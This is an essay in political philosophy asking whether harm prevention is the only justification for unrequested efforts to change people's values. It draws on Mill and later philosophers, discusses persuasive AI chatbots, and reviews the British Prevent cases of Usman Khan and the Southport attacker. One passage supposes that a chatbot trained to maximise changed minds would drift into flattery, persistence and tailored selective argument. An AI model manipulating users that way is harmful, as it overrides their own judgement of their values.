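# Harm Prevention as the Limit on Unrequested Efforts to Change People's Values

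## The harm principle and the changing of other people's values

The harm principle is the rule that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), and philosophers have since debated it mostly in relation to criminal law. It is also relevant to organised efforts to change what people value. Governments and charities run programmes that steer people away from violent extremism, and many of those people never asked for help. An organisation can now use chatbots (AI programs that converse in ordinary language) to attempt something similar with very large numbers of people and on almost any subject.

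Few people object in principle to programmes that steer someone away from a bombing. An obvious explanation is that these programmes protect third parties, as Mill's principle requires. If that is their whole justification, it does not extend to a chatbot that tries to talk people out of values that are merely unpopular, that reasonable people dispute, or that concern only the person who holds them. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether protecting third parties is the whole justification.

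### What Mill's principle covers

Mill's harm principle governs "compulsion and control" generally, and he counted the moral pressure of public opinion as coercion alongside legal penalties. He wrote that the only purpose that entitles anyone to use power over a member of a civilised community against that person's will is "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, bodily or moral, is not enough, and neither is everyone else's belief that a different choice would be wiser. Mill accepted these as reasons for persuading people but not for compelling them, a distinction that matters a great deal for programmes that use only talk.

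Children fall outside the principle, along with anyone below the legal age of adulthood, because they need protection from their own actions as well as from other people's. On Mill's terms, then, a programme for fourteen-year-olds needs no harm-to-others defence. (He also left out what he called "backward states of society", in which he thought a reforming despot legitimate. Hardly anyone would defend that exclusion now.)

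The principle most strongly protects self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct that chiefly affects the person who chooses it. Mill knew that almost anything a person does eventually affects someone else, so he specified that he meant effects "directly, and in the first instance". He placed conscience, thought, feeling and opinion on every subject first in this protected area, which seems to protect values as such from interference. Mill's principle applies to a man who believes that apostates deserve death only because he may act on the belief or help others to do so.

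All this depends on what counts as harm. Joel Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, defined a harm as "a wrongfully set-back interest", as quoted in Collis Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, where "wrongfully" means in violation of someone's rights. A person has an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by, such as their health or their savings. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a cheaper rival suffers a setback but not a harm, because the rival has not violated the shopkeeper's rights. Feinberg added "mediating maxims", fifteen by Tahzib's count, under which consent cancels a harm, and neither trifles nor passing states of mind such as offence, anxiety or boredom count as harms. A neighbour who is disgusted by someone's opinions is therefore not harmed by them.

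### Programmes and their targets

An unrequested value-change programme is an organised effort, begun by others, to change the values or beliefs of people who did not ask for it. A brother who argues over dinner is not running one, and neither is a charity that helps people who come to it wanting to leave a gang. Specialists in extremism distinguish deradicalization, which changes a person's extremist beliefs and values, from disengagement, in which the person gives up violence or leaves a violent group but may keep those beliefs and values.

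Even when a change of this sort succeeds, the person can lose a good deal. *Extremism and the Good Life*, a post on Cardiff University's philosophy blog, mentions the loss of ideals the person was devoted to, of standing within a group, and of a settled sense of who they are. These losses look small when the alternative is a massacre, but they may be just as large for someone whose convictions threaten nobody, and in that case there is no such harm to weigh against them.

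Mill's principle treats the values someone might try to change differently according to whom they affect. A disfavoured value, such as contempt for paid work or a wish to live apart from people of other religions, is one that most people or those in authority dislike, whether or not it harms anyone. A contested value is one on which informed and reasonable people disagree, such as a view about assisted dying. A self-regarding value, such as a willingness to risk death on a mountain, mainly affects the person who holds it. These labels overlap. Approval of political murder is both disfavoured and dangerous, but only the danger counts under Mill's principle. Mill complained that society's "likings and dislikings" had in practice settled most of the rules that law and opinion enforce, and he wanted a test to replace those preferences.

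### The argument in four steps

The case for harm prevention as the limit on such programmes runs as follows.

1. Unrequested programmes against violent extremism are acceptable because they avert violence to others.
2. Nothing else would justify them.
3. Influence against harmless values averts no such violence.
4. So the justification for counter-extremism does not reach influence against harmless values.

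This conclusion rebuts an argument from precedent, which holds that people who accept unrequested efforts to change extremists' values have already accepted the practice and only have to decide whose values to change. It does not show that influencing people against harmless values is wrong, which would take a further premise about all unrequested value change.

The closest published version comes from terrorism studies. Keiran Hardy's *Navigating Radicalization Concepts* (2020) applied Mill's principle to the field's disputes over definitions and concluded that governments may intervene to prevent direct risks of harm, but not to change beliefs that diverge from the mainstream. Hardy therefore preferred disengagement to deradicalization as an aim, and preferred to focus on violent rather than non-violent extremism. This position is stricter than the four steps, which allow changing an extremist's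 beliefs if doing so averts an attack. Hardy's preference for disengagement casts doubt on targeting beliefs even in that case.

Step 1 also needs a qualification. Averting violence is a reason for a programme, but not always a sufficient one. In *Harm*, Andrew Jason Cohen (2018), building on Feinberg, calls the presence of harm a pro tanto reason to interfere, meaning one that has real weight but can be outweighed. A programme that prevented one assault by humiliating ten thousand peaceful people would still be a bad idea.

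### Whether only harm prevention will do

The argument depends on step 2. Saving lives may amply justify a speed limit outside a school, but it does not follow that there is no reason for a limit on another street, where it would only reduce noise. Similarly, the fact that harm prevention justifies one programme does not show that only harm prevention can justify a programme. Without step 2, the argument shows only that one justification does not carry over, and others still might.

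Whether step 2 holds depends on which harm principle one accepts, and James Edwards's *Harm Principles* shows that the literature contains several. On Mill's principle, the use of power is impermissible unless its purpose is to prevent harm. On Feinberg's, in the wording reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, it is "always a good reason" for a criminal law that it would effectively prevent harm to others, provided that there is probably no equally effective alternative with fewer drawbacks. Feinberg also accepted at least one other good reason, the prevention of serious offence. Step 2 therefore follows from Mill's principle, at least for programmes that use compulsion, but not from Feinberg's.

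Feinberg's limits were limits on criminal law. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, notes that Feinberg thought a government could legitimately tax cigarettes partly for the smokers' own good. A value-change programme that doesn't threaten anyone with prison looks more like the tax than like a prohibition.

Mill also supports step 2 less firmly than the famous sentence suggests. He would not let people sell themselves into slavery, a restriction that protects the seller, and he accepted compulsory contributions to public goods such as the common defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* concludes from exceptions like these that harm prevention is neither necessary nor sufficient for restricting liberty. The slavery exception is narrow, since it rests on keeping a person able to choose at all, but it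 still shows that quoting Mill does not establish step 2.

The most direct challenge to the harm principle comes from Allen Buchanan (2026). *The Ethics of Combatting Pernicious Ideological Beliefs* argues that coercive correction of certain beliefs is justifiable in principle for the believer's own sake, whether or not the beliefs harm anyone else. Buchanan holds that ideologies come with habits of mind that shield them from evidence, so argument may fail. Some also damage a person's "theory of mind", the ability to work out from behaviour what other people intend and believe, and Buchanan finds this closely analogous to serious mental illness. The proposed remedy is a form of soft paternalism, interfering for a person's own good only when their choice may not be informed or voluntary. It aims to restore a competence that the ideology has impaired.

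If Buchanan is right, step 2 is false, because a programme for extremists could be justified without appeal to anyone else's safety. But Buchanan's argument would do little to justify efforts to change harmless values, because it applies where competence has failed, and a mountaineer or a supporter of assisted dying has usually lost no ability to read other people. The danger is misdiagnosis, because people easily believe that their opponents cannot think straight, and a body that wanted to correct a disfavoured value would have a strong incentive to describe it as an impairment.

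Legal moralism is another way around step 2. It holds that the immorality of conduct is itself a reason to prohibit it, even where the conduct harms and offends no one. Applied to values, it would justify trying to change a racist's belief simply because the belief is wrong, even if the racist never voices it or acts on it. Unlike Buchanan's rationale, it would cover a great many disfavoured values. It is also very nearly what Mill set out to exclude, since someone has to decide which values are immoral, and in practice that will be the majority or the people who run the programme.

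Edwards adds that what a harm principle governs depends on the reason for holding it. One possible reason is that a state has no right to impose a duty on anyone unless breaking it would give some other person a grievance. A principle held for that reason covers coercive law and has no bearing on a chatbot run by a private company. Another possible reason is that the criminal law is clumsy and does damage its makers cannot control, some of it to people who do not deserve it, so that only preventing harm could justify its use. A principle held for that reason covers any tool that is clumsy in the same way, legal or not, which might include a programme that marks peaceful people as suspects but probably not a single polite message. Anyone who wants Mill's principle to restrain persuasive software has to supply a reason that fits such software, and it isn't clear that either of these does.

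### Harm and the rights it presupposes

Whether step 3 holds depends on what has to be harmful, even though influence against a harmless value can hardly prevent that value's harms. Edwards separates principles that consider whether the conduct is harmful from principles that consider the likely effects of interfering with it. In the standard example, a man slips into a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves without a trace. He harms nobody, but a ban on all trespass may still prevent harm, because without it more people would enter houses and some of them would meet the owner. Applied to values, the same reasoning would allow a programme to work on thousands of people who would never hurt anyone, provided that this probably stopped the few who would. Mill's own principle, as Edwards reads it, depends on the purpose of whoever exercises the power, so an honest aim of preventing violence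 could satisfy it here too. On either reading, the harmlessness of one person's beliefs does not settle whether a programme may include that person.

The philosopher Joseph Raz raised a deeper worry. In the passages of *The Morality of Freedom* that Tahzib discusses, Raz argued that a person can harm another by denying them what they are due, even if this leaves them no worse off than before. If so, nobody can say what counts as harm until they have a moral theory of what people owe one another. Without such a theory, Raz wrote, the harm principle lacks "specific concrete content". Appealing to harm to work out someone's rights is then circular, because identifying the harm requires already knowing the rights.

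Raz used this point to argue that a state can promote good lives while keeping to the harm principle, because governments have a duty to provide people with valuable ways of living and harm them by failing in it. Tahzib shows how easily the same form of argument can justify other policies, such as seat-belt laws. It even seems to justify an inquisition, if people have an interest in escaping damnation. Tahzib rules the inquisition out by requiring that the underlying moral theory be at least minimally plausible, or faithful to the motives behind the harm principle, but much that Mill would have disliked could pass the plausibility test. For example, a ministry that wished to correct unpopular opinions about family life could claim that citizens have a right to live among people with sound values, that leaving the opinions alone denies them this, and that its programme therefore prevents harm.

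One way to avoid this problem is to define harm without mentioning rights. Under the most common such definition, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Tahzib's counterexamples to this definition are hard to answer. If someone buys a coffee to give away and then drinks it himself, the definition implies that he has harmed the person who would have received it. It also implies that an attacker does no harm if he breaks a victim's leg moments before someone else would have broken both. In *The harm principle*, Nils Holtug (2002) considered a range of moral and non-moral definitions of harm and found none that yields a plausible principle.

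Edwards is less pessimistic. On one view he considers plausible, people are harmed when their prospects in life get worse, as typically happens with a broken arm but not with an insult. Someone who keeps to that meaning and considers the effects of interfering does not have to stretch the word "harm" whenever a ban seems right, so the principle keeps some content.

The dispute hardly matters for violent extremism. Murder ruins the victim's prospects and violates their rights, so every serious definition of harm includes it. Raz's worry therefore does little to weaken step 1. It weakens step 3 far more, especially when the value is contested. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills someone, so calling its defenders' view harmless already takes a side. The four steps work best for values at the extremes, where nearly everyone agrees about who has a right to what.

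### The cases

Eight sets of cases test different parts of the argument. Mill's own examples, missionaries among them, test whether his principle limits persuasion at all. The histories of two British attackers bear on step 1 because they raise the question of whether counter-extremism programmes should target violence or belief. Search advertising against extremist recruitment uses redirection, which means showing someone alternative material or a support service when their searches or messages suggest risk. It raises the question of how much evidence of danger a programme needs before it acts. Chatbots that respond to extremist talk raise the same question in private conversations.

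The remaining cases do not centre on violence. AI dialogues against conspiracy beliefs test whether step 3 still holds when harm is indirect, reaching others only through further choices or only when many people act alike. Counterspeech, which challenges hateful speech instead of removing it, tests whether the step holds for cultural harm, which is done by shaping the attitudes and norms under which others must live. A University of Zurich experiment on the discussion site Reddit concerned contested opinions, and it tests whether preventing harm can justify influencing them. When chatbots discourage self-regarding choices, the person's own good is usually the only justification available, and Mill held that this was never enough to justify compulsion.

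## Mill's own cases of unrequested persuasion

The most serious objection to treating harm as the limit comes from Mill. His principle restricts compulsion, and *On Liberty* more than once encourages people to press their opinions on others who have not asked to hear them. If talking someone out of a value does not have to be justified by preventing harm, then a polite chatbot may argue against mountaineering without that justification, and it would hardly matter that the case for counter-extremism programmes does not extend to the chatbot.

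### What Mill allowed

In the first chapter, Mill allowed persuasion for a person's own good, including "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him".

In the fourth chapter, Mill feared that readers would mistake his doctrine for "selfish indifference", and he answered that people ought to do far more than they did to promote one another's good. They may offer another adult arguments and exhortations, which may be "even obtruded on him", meaning pushed on him without his asking. Mill thought the manners of his day made people too slow to point out each other's faults. His one condition was that the recipient remain "the final judge".

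The Mormons were a harder case for Mill. They had settled in a desert after a mob killed their founder and their neighbours drove them out. Many people in England still said openly that it would be right to send an expedition to make them conform, chiefly because they practised polygamy. Mill detested polygamy and thought it infringed the principle of liberty itself, because it bound wives without binding husbands in return. He still opposed force, because the wives had entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, and he saw no ground for outsiders to intervene so long as the community attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. He wrote of the critics, "Let them send missionaries, if they please, to preach against it".

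A mission of this kind is an unrequested value-change programme, since outsiders organise it and the Mormons had not invited them. It differs from a campaign against mountaineering because Mill thought polygamy was bad for people other than the husbands who chose it. But he approved of missionaries just after rejecting the argument for force, so his approval cannot have depended on a harm that would justify force. In the last chapter, he states the general rule that society may respond with "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance" even where conduct affects nobody else's interests.

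This weakens step 2 of the argument, the claim that only preventing violence would justify programmes against extremism. On Mill's view, a programme limited to talking to people does not need that justification. Step 2 still holds for programmes that compel people, for instance by making attendance a condition of release from prison.

Mill also argued that if people may do something at their own risk, they must be free to advise each other about it: "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." So anyone who wanted the law to stop a charity's chatbot would have to show that the chatbot harms someone. Mill had doubts only about advisers who profit from their advice, such as the keeper of a gambling-house, and he declined to decide whether the law could punish the keeper while leaving the gambler alone. He was firmer about alcohol dealers, and thought their interest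 in drunkenness justified state restrictions on them. A company that earned money each time it changed someone's mind would be a roughly similar case.

### Public opinion and uniformity

One reply is that Mill's principle also restrains "the moral coercion of public opinion". He thought social tyranny could be worse than political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". A system that talks to an entire population may fit this description.

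On a closer reading, Mill's harm principle fits unrequested persuasion less well, because Mill thought that opinion coerces through penalties. He accepted some penalties as unavoidable. People may avoid a man whose habits they despise and warn their friends about him, even if he suffers severely as a result, but they may not add to his suffering to punish him. A private conversation with a chatbot involves neither kind of penalty. It is less coercive in this respect than village gossip, because the neighbours never hear of it and a user who remains unconvinced loses only time. If the chatbot's operator gave worse service to users with the wrong opinions, or passed their names to an employer, Mill would have required harm to others to justify it, as he did for any other penalty.

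Chapter 3 is more useful to a critic of mass persuasion. Mill compared human nature to a tree that has to grow according to its own inward forces, and he believed that England was losing the variety such growth produces. Hardly any of the causes he listed of this loss involve coercion. They include wider schooling, better communications, the growth of commerce, and people of all classes who "now read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". He accused English philanthropists of working at "making a people all alike". A system that moved millions of people towards one approved set of values would produce that sameness, even if each conversation was courteous.

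But Mill's remedy for uniformity was to convince the intelligent part of the public that differences are good, "even though not for the better". He did not propose to ban railways or newspapers. He would therefore have counted uniformity against a campaign, and heavily if the campaign aimed at harmless eccentricities, but this does not amount to a rule that campaigns must prevent harm. How much uniformity results also depends on how the system works, since one that helped people think through their own commitments might leave a population more varied than before.

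Mill was stricter with governments. He condemned every attempt by the state to "bias the conclusions of its citizens on disputed subjects", and he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He wanted public examinations on religion and politics to test only knowledge of who holds which opinions and on what grounds, so that children would grow up as "instructed churchmen, or instructed dissenters". This limit on influence over contested values applies whether or not the influence involves compulsion or harm. A health ministry's chatbot would break it by arguing for or against assisted dying, but would respect it if supporters and opponents came away better informed and still disagreeing.

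The political theorist Corey Brettschneider, whom Fox (2016) discusses, would not hold the state to that standard. He argues that a democracy must let people express hateful beliefs but should also rebut those beliefs and try to persuade citizens to adopt its founding values. Fox objects that Brettschneider is not alert enough to the dangers of non-rational persuasion. Brettschneider and Mill could agree if the equality of citizens were not a "disputed subject". But racists dispute it, and Mill gave no test for when a dispute requires the state to stay neutral.

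### One missionary and one system

It may be that influence can become power over someone without any penalty. To test this, compare one missionary in the desert with one system that talks privately with millions of people, knows a great deal about each of them, and is far more persuasive than any preacher. (How persuasive real systems are is an empirical matter, which the Zurich experiment on Reddit tried to measure.)

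Reaching more people does not in itself give a speaker power over any particular listener. A missionary who has no power over a farmer does not gain it by also preaching at the next farm. But the number of people reached does affect uniformity and how much harm a mistake can do, because a bad argument that misleads a valley when a missionary makes it may mislead a country when a system does.

Being persuasive is not enough to give someone power over others either. A good geometry teacher convinces almost every pupil of Pythagoras's theorem without ruling any of them. The pupils believe it because the proof works, and the teacher could not have convinced them of the opposite as easily. But suppose a system could talk the same woman out of mountaineering on Monday and back into it on Tuesday, depending on its instructions. The operator would then be choosing her values, and she would be the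 "final judge" in name only. That looks like power over her, even though nobody has compelled her.

Mill's view of who benefits from debate explains why privacy matters. He expected debate to help the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who hears both sides, but not committed partisans, who often become more stubborn. A missionary preaching in a Mormon settlement has bystanders, and a Mormon elder can answer him in front of them. Mill insisted on this freedom to answer when he refused to count silencing the teachers as a fair means of opposing their doctrine. A private chat has no bystanders, and opponents who don't know what was argued there can't rebut it.

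Competition is a related difference. *Escaping Paternalism*, a book by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, offers criteria for telling innocuous interventions from troubling ones. According to the blog post *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, they include whether the intervention is invited, whether it is coercive, and whether its environment is competitive or monopolistic. The missionary and the system are both uninvited, but the missionary has many rivals, while the system may have few if most people rely on one company's assistant for their information.

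A persuader who knows each listener in detail can mislead them in a way that is easier to miss. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines an honest politician called Peter who campaigns only with sound arguments based on evidence. Peter collects data on voters, shows each of them only the arguments most likely to work on that person, and shows nothing to those he cannot win. Mitchell argues that Peter misleads voters without lying, because they assume he is following the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational norm that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. They therefore think they have heard roughly his whole case, when he has hidden whatever they would dislike.

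One defence of Peter is that he has to be brief. Mitchell replies that an online campaign repeats its messages many times, so Peter could have used the same number of messages to set out everything. Mitchell extends the point to any attempt to get a population to do or believe something. A missionary who preaches one sermon to a crowd cannot mislead people in this way, or not nearly as well, because everyone hears the whole sermon, whichever part convinces them.

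These are all differences of degree, and some missions have run schools, held local monopolies and known their converts well. Any line between advice and control would be arbitrary. But a person has much less chance to refuse than the Mormons would have had with Mill's missionaries if she hears only one side, in private, from a source that chooses its arguments to suit her and could have argued the opposite just as successfully.

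### Disrespect in giving reasons

Mill took it for granted that people can reason with someone without wronging them. George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) disputes this. Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in matters that are theirs to decide. The distrust may be of their ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. Suppose a woman leaves a law firm to make pots, and her father sends her a new study of potters' incomes every morning. Even if the studies are all accurate, he insults her by assuming that she never thought about money, and he keeps reopening a decision that is hers to make.

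Many programmes against self-regarding values would fit this description, because people usually start them in the belief that others are choosing badly. A programme to protect third parties need not fit it. Someone who talks a man out of a bombing is acting for the sake of the people he would have killed, and needs no view about how well the man judges his own interests. Tsai's argument therefore adds a reason, missing from the four steps, to think worse of unrequested persuasion when the value harms nobody else. But this reason depends on the persuader's motive and manner, so a programme that told people one useful thing they did not know, once and without condescension, could avoid the charge.

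The charge is harder to avoid when the persuader has personal knowledge of the person. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that state paternalism has one advantage over paternalism between individuals, because general laws distinguish less finely between people and so carry less risk of stigma. A cigarette tax implies nothing about any particular smoker, but a system loses this advantage when it reads one smoker's messages and then brings up her habit.

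Two replies to Tsai give different explanations of what can be wrong with rational persuasion. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that persuading someone rationally can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will, not because it makes her life less valuable. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of her own understanding. If the wrong lies in acting against her will, it matters a great deal whether she has told the persuader to stop. A first message is not contrary to her will merely because she didn't ask for it, but a second message sent after she has refused plainly is.

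In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) starts from the more favourable view that offering people reasons on a moral matter is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. That seems right about many conversations. It suggests that never challenging anyone's harmless values would also be a little insulting, because it would treat adults as if they could not cope with disagreement.

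Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish persuading people from shaping their choices, or steering them through flaws in how they deliberate. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their view that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even when the same flaws would have influenced the choice just as strongly anyway. Hausman and Welch admit that persuaders may deceive themselves, and that a soft smile or an air of authority may win someone over when the argument did not, but they maintain that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains".

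Software has no attitude, so this test has to apply to the people who build it. If they train a system to maximise the number of users who change their minds, they have chosen the result without specifying how the system should reach it. Training will then favour flattery or persistence wherever these work better than evidence. That would be shaping, even if most of the transcripts showed reasoned discussion.

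### What the grievance and clumsiness arguments leave out

None of this shows that only harm prevention can justify such influence. Edwards gives only a sketch of the two possible grounds for a harm principle, grievance and clumsiness, and both are hard to apply to precise influence that does not coerce.

The grievance argument needs a second premise, that nobody else has a grievance unless the conduct harms them or puts them at risk. With that premise, the argument forbids a state from forcing anyone to give up a harmless practice. It does not rule out advertising against the practice, because an advertisement imposes no duty that anyone could breach. Another version covers coercion by anyone, so it would forbid an employer from threatening to sack believers, but it would not apply to a chatbot that makes no threats.

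The clumsiness argument depends on the premise, which Edwards does not defend, that only preventing harm could make up for the damage that criminal law does. Prison may leave people traumatised or addicted and wreck their family relationships. An accusation can spoil a person's prospects even if no court convicts them. Even before anyone breaks a new law, cautious people give up lawful activities that resemble the forbidden one. Members of a religious group may see a ban on one of their practices as contempt for their whole way of life and lose some self-respect.

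Part of this also applies to persuasion. If a system contacted every member of a small sect about their views on marriage, the members could reasonably conclude that someone powerful despised them. People who discovered that it had selected them by reading their messages might become guarded in what they wrote. But designers can limit the damage in ways that legislators cannot, by testing the wording on volunteers, leaving out people who are likely to take it badly, and stopping the programme within an hour. The clumsiness argument therefore applies less to more precise tools. Yet precise knowledge of each person was one reason the system was more worrying than the missionary, so clumsiness cannot be the ground for restricting it.

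A harm limit on this kind of influence needs a premise about power that does not depend on coercion or side effects. One candidate is that nobody may exercise decisive, one-sided influence over other adults' values without their agreement, except to prevent harm to others. This would restrain the system without restricting the ordinary missionary. It also has some support in Mill. He thought that the power to compel others corrupts whoever has it, and the power to choose other people's values might corrupt an operator in much the same way.

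This premise is weakest in its exception. If the influence is wrong because it is one-sided, then letting rivals join the conversation would fix it, whatever value was at issue, and asking permission first might too. It is unclear why preventing harm to others should be the only other thing that makes the influence acceptable. The reason is probably that preventing serious harm excuses many acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as lying to a man who is looking for his intended victim. But in that case preventing harm only excuses unfair influence, so fair influence can be acceptable without preventing any harm.

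### Fair means as the limit

Cholbi (2016) finds two ideas about paternalism in Mill's remarks. The first is that paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's liberty to act as they wish. The second concerns the means used to influence people. Mill ruled out compulsion and control but allowed reasoning and entreaty, which suggests to Cholbi that paternalism is essentially the attempt to move people by something other than reasons.

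*On Liberty* offers some help in deciding which means are fair. Mill told opponents of Mormon doctrine that they could resist its spread among their own people "by any fair means", and the only means he ruled out there was silencing its teachers. In chapter 2 he listed the gravest faults of controversy as arguing sophistically, suppressing facts or arguments, misstating the case and misrepresenting the other side. He thought the worst thing a polemicist can do is brand opponents as bad and immoral people. He said holders of unpopular opinions suffer most from this because they are few and hardly anyone else cares whether they get justice. A campaign against a disfavoured value could easily brand the people who hold it as immoral and be applauded for doing so.

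Judging persuasion by whether its means are fair gives different verdicts from judging it by whether it prevents harm. A chatbot that says who runs it, argues honestly against mountaineering, and stops when the user asks is fair but averts no harm to others. One that poses as a fellow recruit to talk a man out of a bombing is unfair but may save dozens of lives. Many people would probably accept both, which neither test can explain alone. A combined rule can explain it by allowing fair persuasion whether or not it prevents harm, but allowing unfair or overpowering influence only to prevent serious harm. This fits Mill's text better than the claim that only harm prevention could justify an unrequested programme. It also means that critics of a chatbot have to find fault with how it works, not just show that the value it opposes is harmless.

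The combined rule depends heavily on what counts as fair, and using only reasons does not settle whether persuasion is fair. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, argue that some rational persuasion is pro tanto wrong because it shares features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong, and that online settings are especially conducive to it. If they are right, a system that selects arguments for each user may be unfair even when every argument is sound. That selection may also account for much of the system's effectiveness.

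Mill wanted public opinion rather than the law to deal with unfair argument. He wrote that people so often misrepresent their opponents in good faith that an observer rarely has adequate grounds to blame them, and that a court would do worse. That reason is weaker for software. A company decides what to train its system to do and can record every conversation, so an inspector could find out which arguments the system withheld and from whom, which nobody could have done with a missionary.

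## Two British attackers and the aims of counter-extremism programmes

If overpowering influence is acceptable only when it prevents serious harm, the purpose of counter-extremism programmes matters a great deal. A programme that exists to stop killings is a poor precedent for correcting people's opinions, much weaker than one that exists to correct opinions and incidentally stops some killings.

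Britain's main programme is Prevent, whose official aim is to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Two people who later committed murder had contact with it. Usman Khan was mentored about his beliefs but later killed two people. The Southport attacker received no mentoring, largely because police officers could not find an ideology for a mentor to address.

### Khan and his mentors

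Khan was a convicted terrorist who, according to Duffy (2021), had plotted to blow up the London Stock Exchange. He took part in two state deradicalization programmes and then joined Learning Together, a Cambridge University scheme whose staff believed terrorists could change. In 2019 he killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall in London.

One of the state programmes was the Desistance and Disengagement Programme, the part of Prevent for people already involved in terrorism. It works on participants' beliefs as well as their conduct, although its name refers only to conduct. In *Lessons for Prevent*, a review for the Home Secretary, Anderson (2025) described its mentoring as theological, ideological and practical. Duffy adds that participants must meet their mentors twice a week.

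Requiring participants to attend is compulsion in Mill's sense, and on his principle only preventing harm to others can justify it. Khan's record easily justified the requirement, but it would also have justified a curfew, which has nothing to do with beliefs. So the fact that the state could fairly make him see a theologian does not show that the state aimed to correct his theology, and the mentoring may have been one more precaution.

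Khan's attack is poor evidence for preferring either aim, because he had given up neither violence nor, as far as anyone can tell, the beliefs behind it. Someone who distrusts deradicalization can say that mentoring failed to change him, and someone who favours it can say that he killed because nobody had changed him.

The case shows how hard it is to check whether beliefs have changed. Police can search a man's flat for weapons, but they mostly have to rely on what he tells them to learn what he believes, and a man on a compulsory programme has reasons to say what they want to hear. Duffy suspects that telling sincere participants from insincere ones may be even harder than changing minds. Some participants resist openly, and Duffy recounts that Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, found extremists in prison wearing headphones or pretending to sleep to disrupt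 their sessions. Hall thought official schemes had shifted their emphasis towards disengagement because trying to change beliefs is "a perilous endeavour".

Anderson reports an independent evaluation of the programme by the research institute RAND Europe. Of 38 cases between April 2018 and March 2020, 39% (about 15 people) made progress towards rejecting extremist beliefs, and 58% (about 22) showed positive changes in attitude or motivation. The sample is small, and the results concern attitudes, not later violence. Khan's attack fell within those two years, so a programme can look moderately successful on these measures even when one of its participants murders two people during the same period.

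### Three referrals and no ideology

The Southport attacker was seventeen when he murdered three girls and tried to murder eight other children and two adults at a dance class in July 2024. Teachers had referred him to Prevent three times, first when he was thirteen. Mill's principle protects only adults, so it would not have ruled out helping him, but the officers' reasons still show what they thought Prevent was for.

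The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) reconstructed those reasons from police case notes. In December 2019 the boy's school reported that he had admitted taking a knife into his previous school ten times, had researched American school shootings during a computing lesson, and had asked for a picture of a severed head. Within a week he went back to the previous school with a knife and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. According to the notes, he also said that a terrorist attack, probably the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, had been a good thing.

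Two officers visited him at home in January 2020. They recorded that he showed no extremist views or ideology, and that he had aimed his violence at people he accused of bullying him. Prevent closed the case at the end of the month. There is no record that anyone had received the results from his devices or the school's list of his searches by then.

In February 2021 a pupil showed a teacher some of his social media posts about the Libyan dictator Gaddafi, and officers closed the resulting referral in just over two weeks. In April a teacher saw a search about a London bomb on his screen and noticed his keen interest in MI5 and the IRA. An officer put this down to an interest in world news typical of autism, and the case closed in May.

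The reviewer judged that the first decision had depended on whether the boy had an ideology, and that he should have gone to Channel, the part of Prevent in which a panel of local agencies offers people support, often including a mentor. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, concluded that all three referrals should have reached a Channel panel. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, Home Secretary Mahmood said that rejecting him because he had no fixed ideology had gone against the guidance at the time. Prevent staff had received a letter in June 2019 asking them to consider people obsessed with massacres, even those with no particular target.

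Ideology was one of several reasons for the failure. Officers believed that other agencies were already looking after the boy. They also entered his surname differently each time, and the supervisor on the second referral could not find the first. The reviewer had only the records and could not interview the officers, so it is uncertain how much each reason contributed.

Still, the law gives officers a reason to ask about ideology. An act counts as terrorism in Britain only if it is meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Police may send someone to Channel only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. Anderson points out that an extreme ideology is legally neither necessary nor sufficient for entry, but that in practice officers have often wanted evidence of one.

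In Anderson's figures for 2023–24, cases with neither an ideology nor a terrorism risk made up 44% of referrals but only 12% of the people Channel took on. Extreme right-wing cases made up 19% of referrals and 45% of those taken on. Channel took on roughly one in fifty of the people without an ideology and one in six of the right-wing cases. Some gap is to be expected, because officers had judged that people in the "no ideology" categories posed no terrorism risk. But the Southport attacker's case shows that officers can reach that judgement because they have found no ideology.

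The filter may exist because the authorities care about extremist belief for its own sake. A more practical explanation is that counter-terrorism police, who assess the referrals, have particular expertise and limited time. They told Anderson that taking in people without an ideology might weaken their ability to detect real terrorist threats. On this account, they leave other violent people to other services, which is compatible with harm prevention as the aim, provided that those services deal with them. The Southport Inquiry's most important conclusion was that nobody dealt with the danger this boy posed. It fell between the remits of Prevent, child protection and family support, and each service kept passing him on.

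### What changed after Southport

Anderson recommended in 2025 that Prevent stay open to people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no ideology. The Home Office accepted this and all his other recommendations in its *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026). Under guidance from February 2026, staff can make or accept a referral even when the person has no clear ideology.

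By July 2026, Channel offered practical mentoring and family support as well as ideological mentoring, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). Police could no longer close a repeat referral without a senior officer's approval. Ministers were also introducing an offence of planning a mass-casualty attack, because planning one without an ideology was not a crime, as Mahmood had told Parliament. The inquiry's second phase, on how the state should handle people fixated on violence, is due to report in spring 2027.

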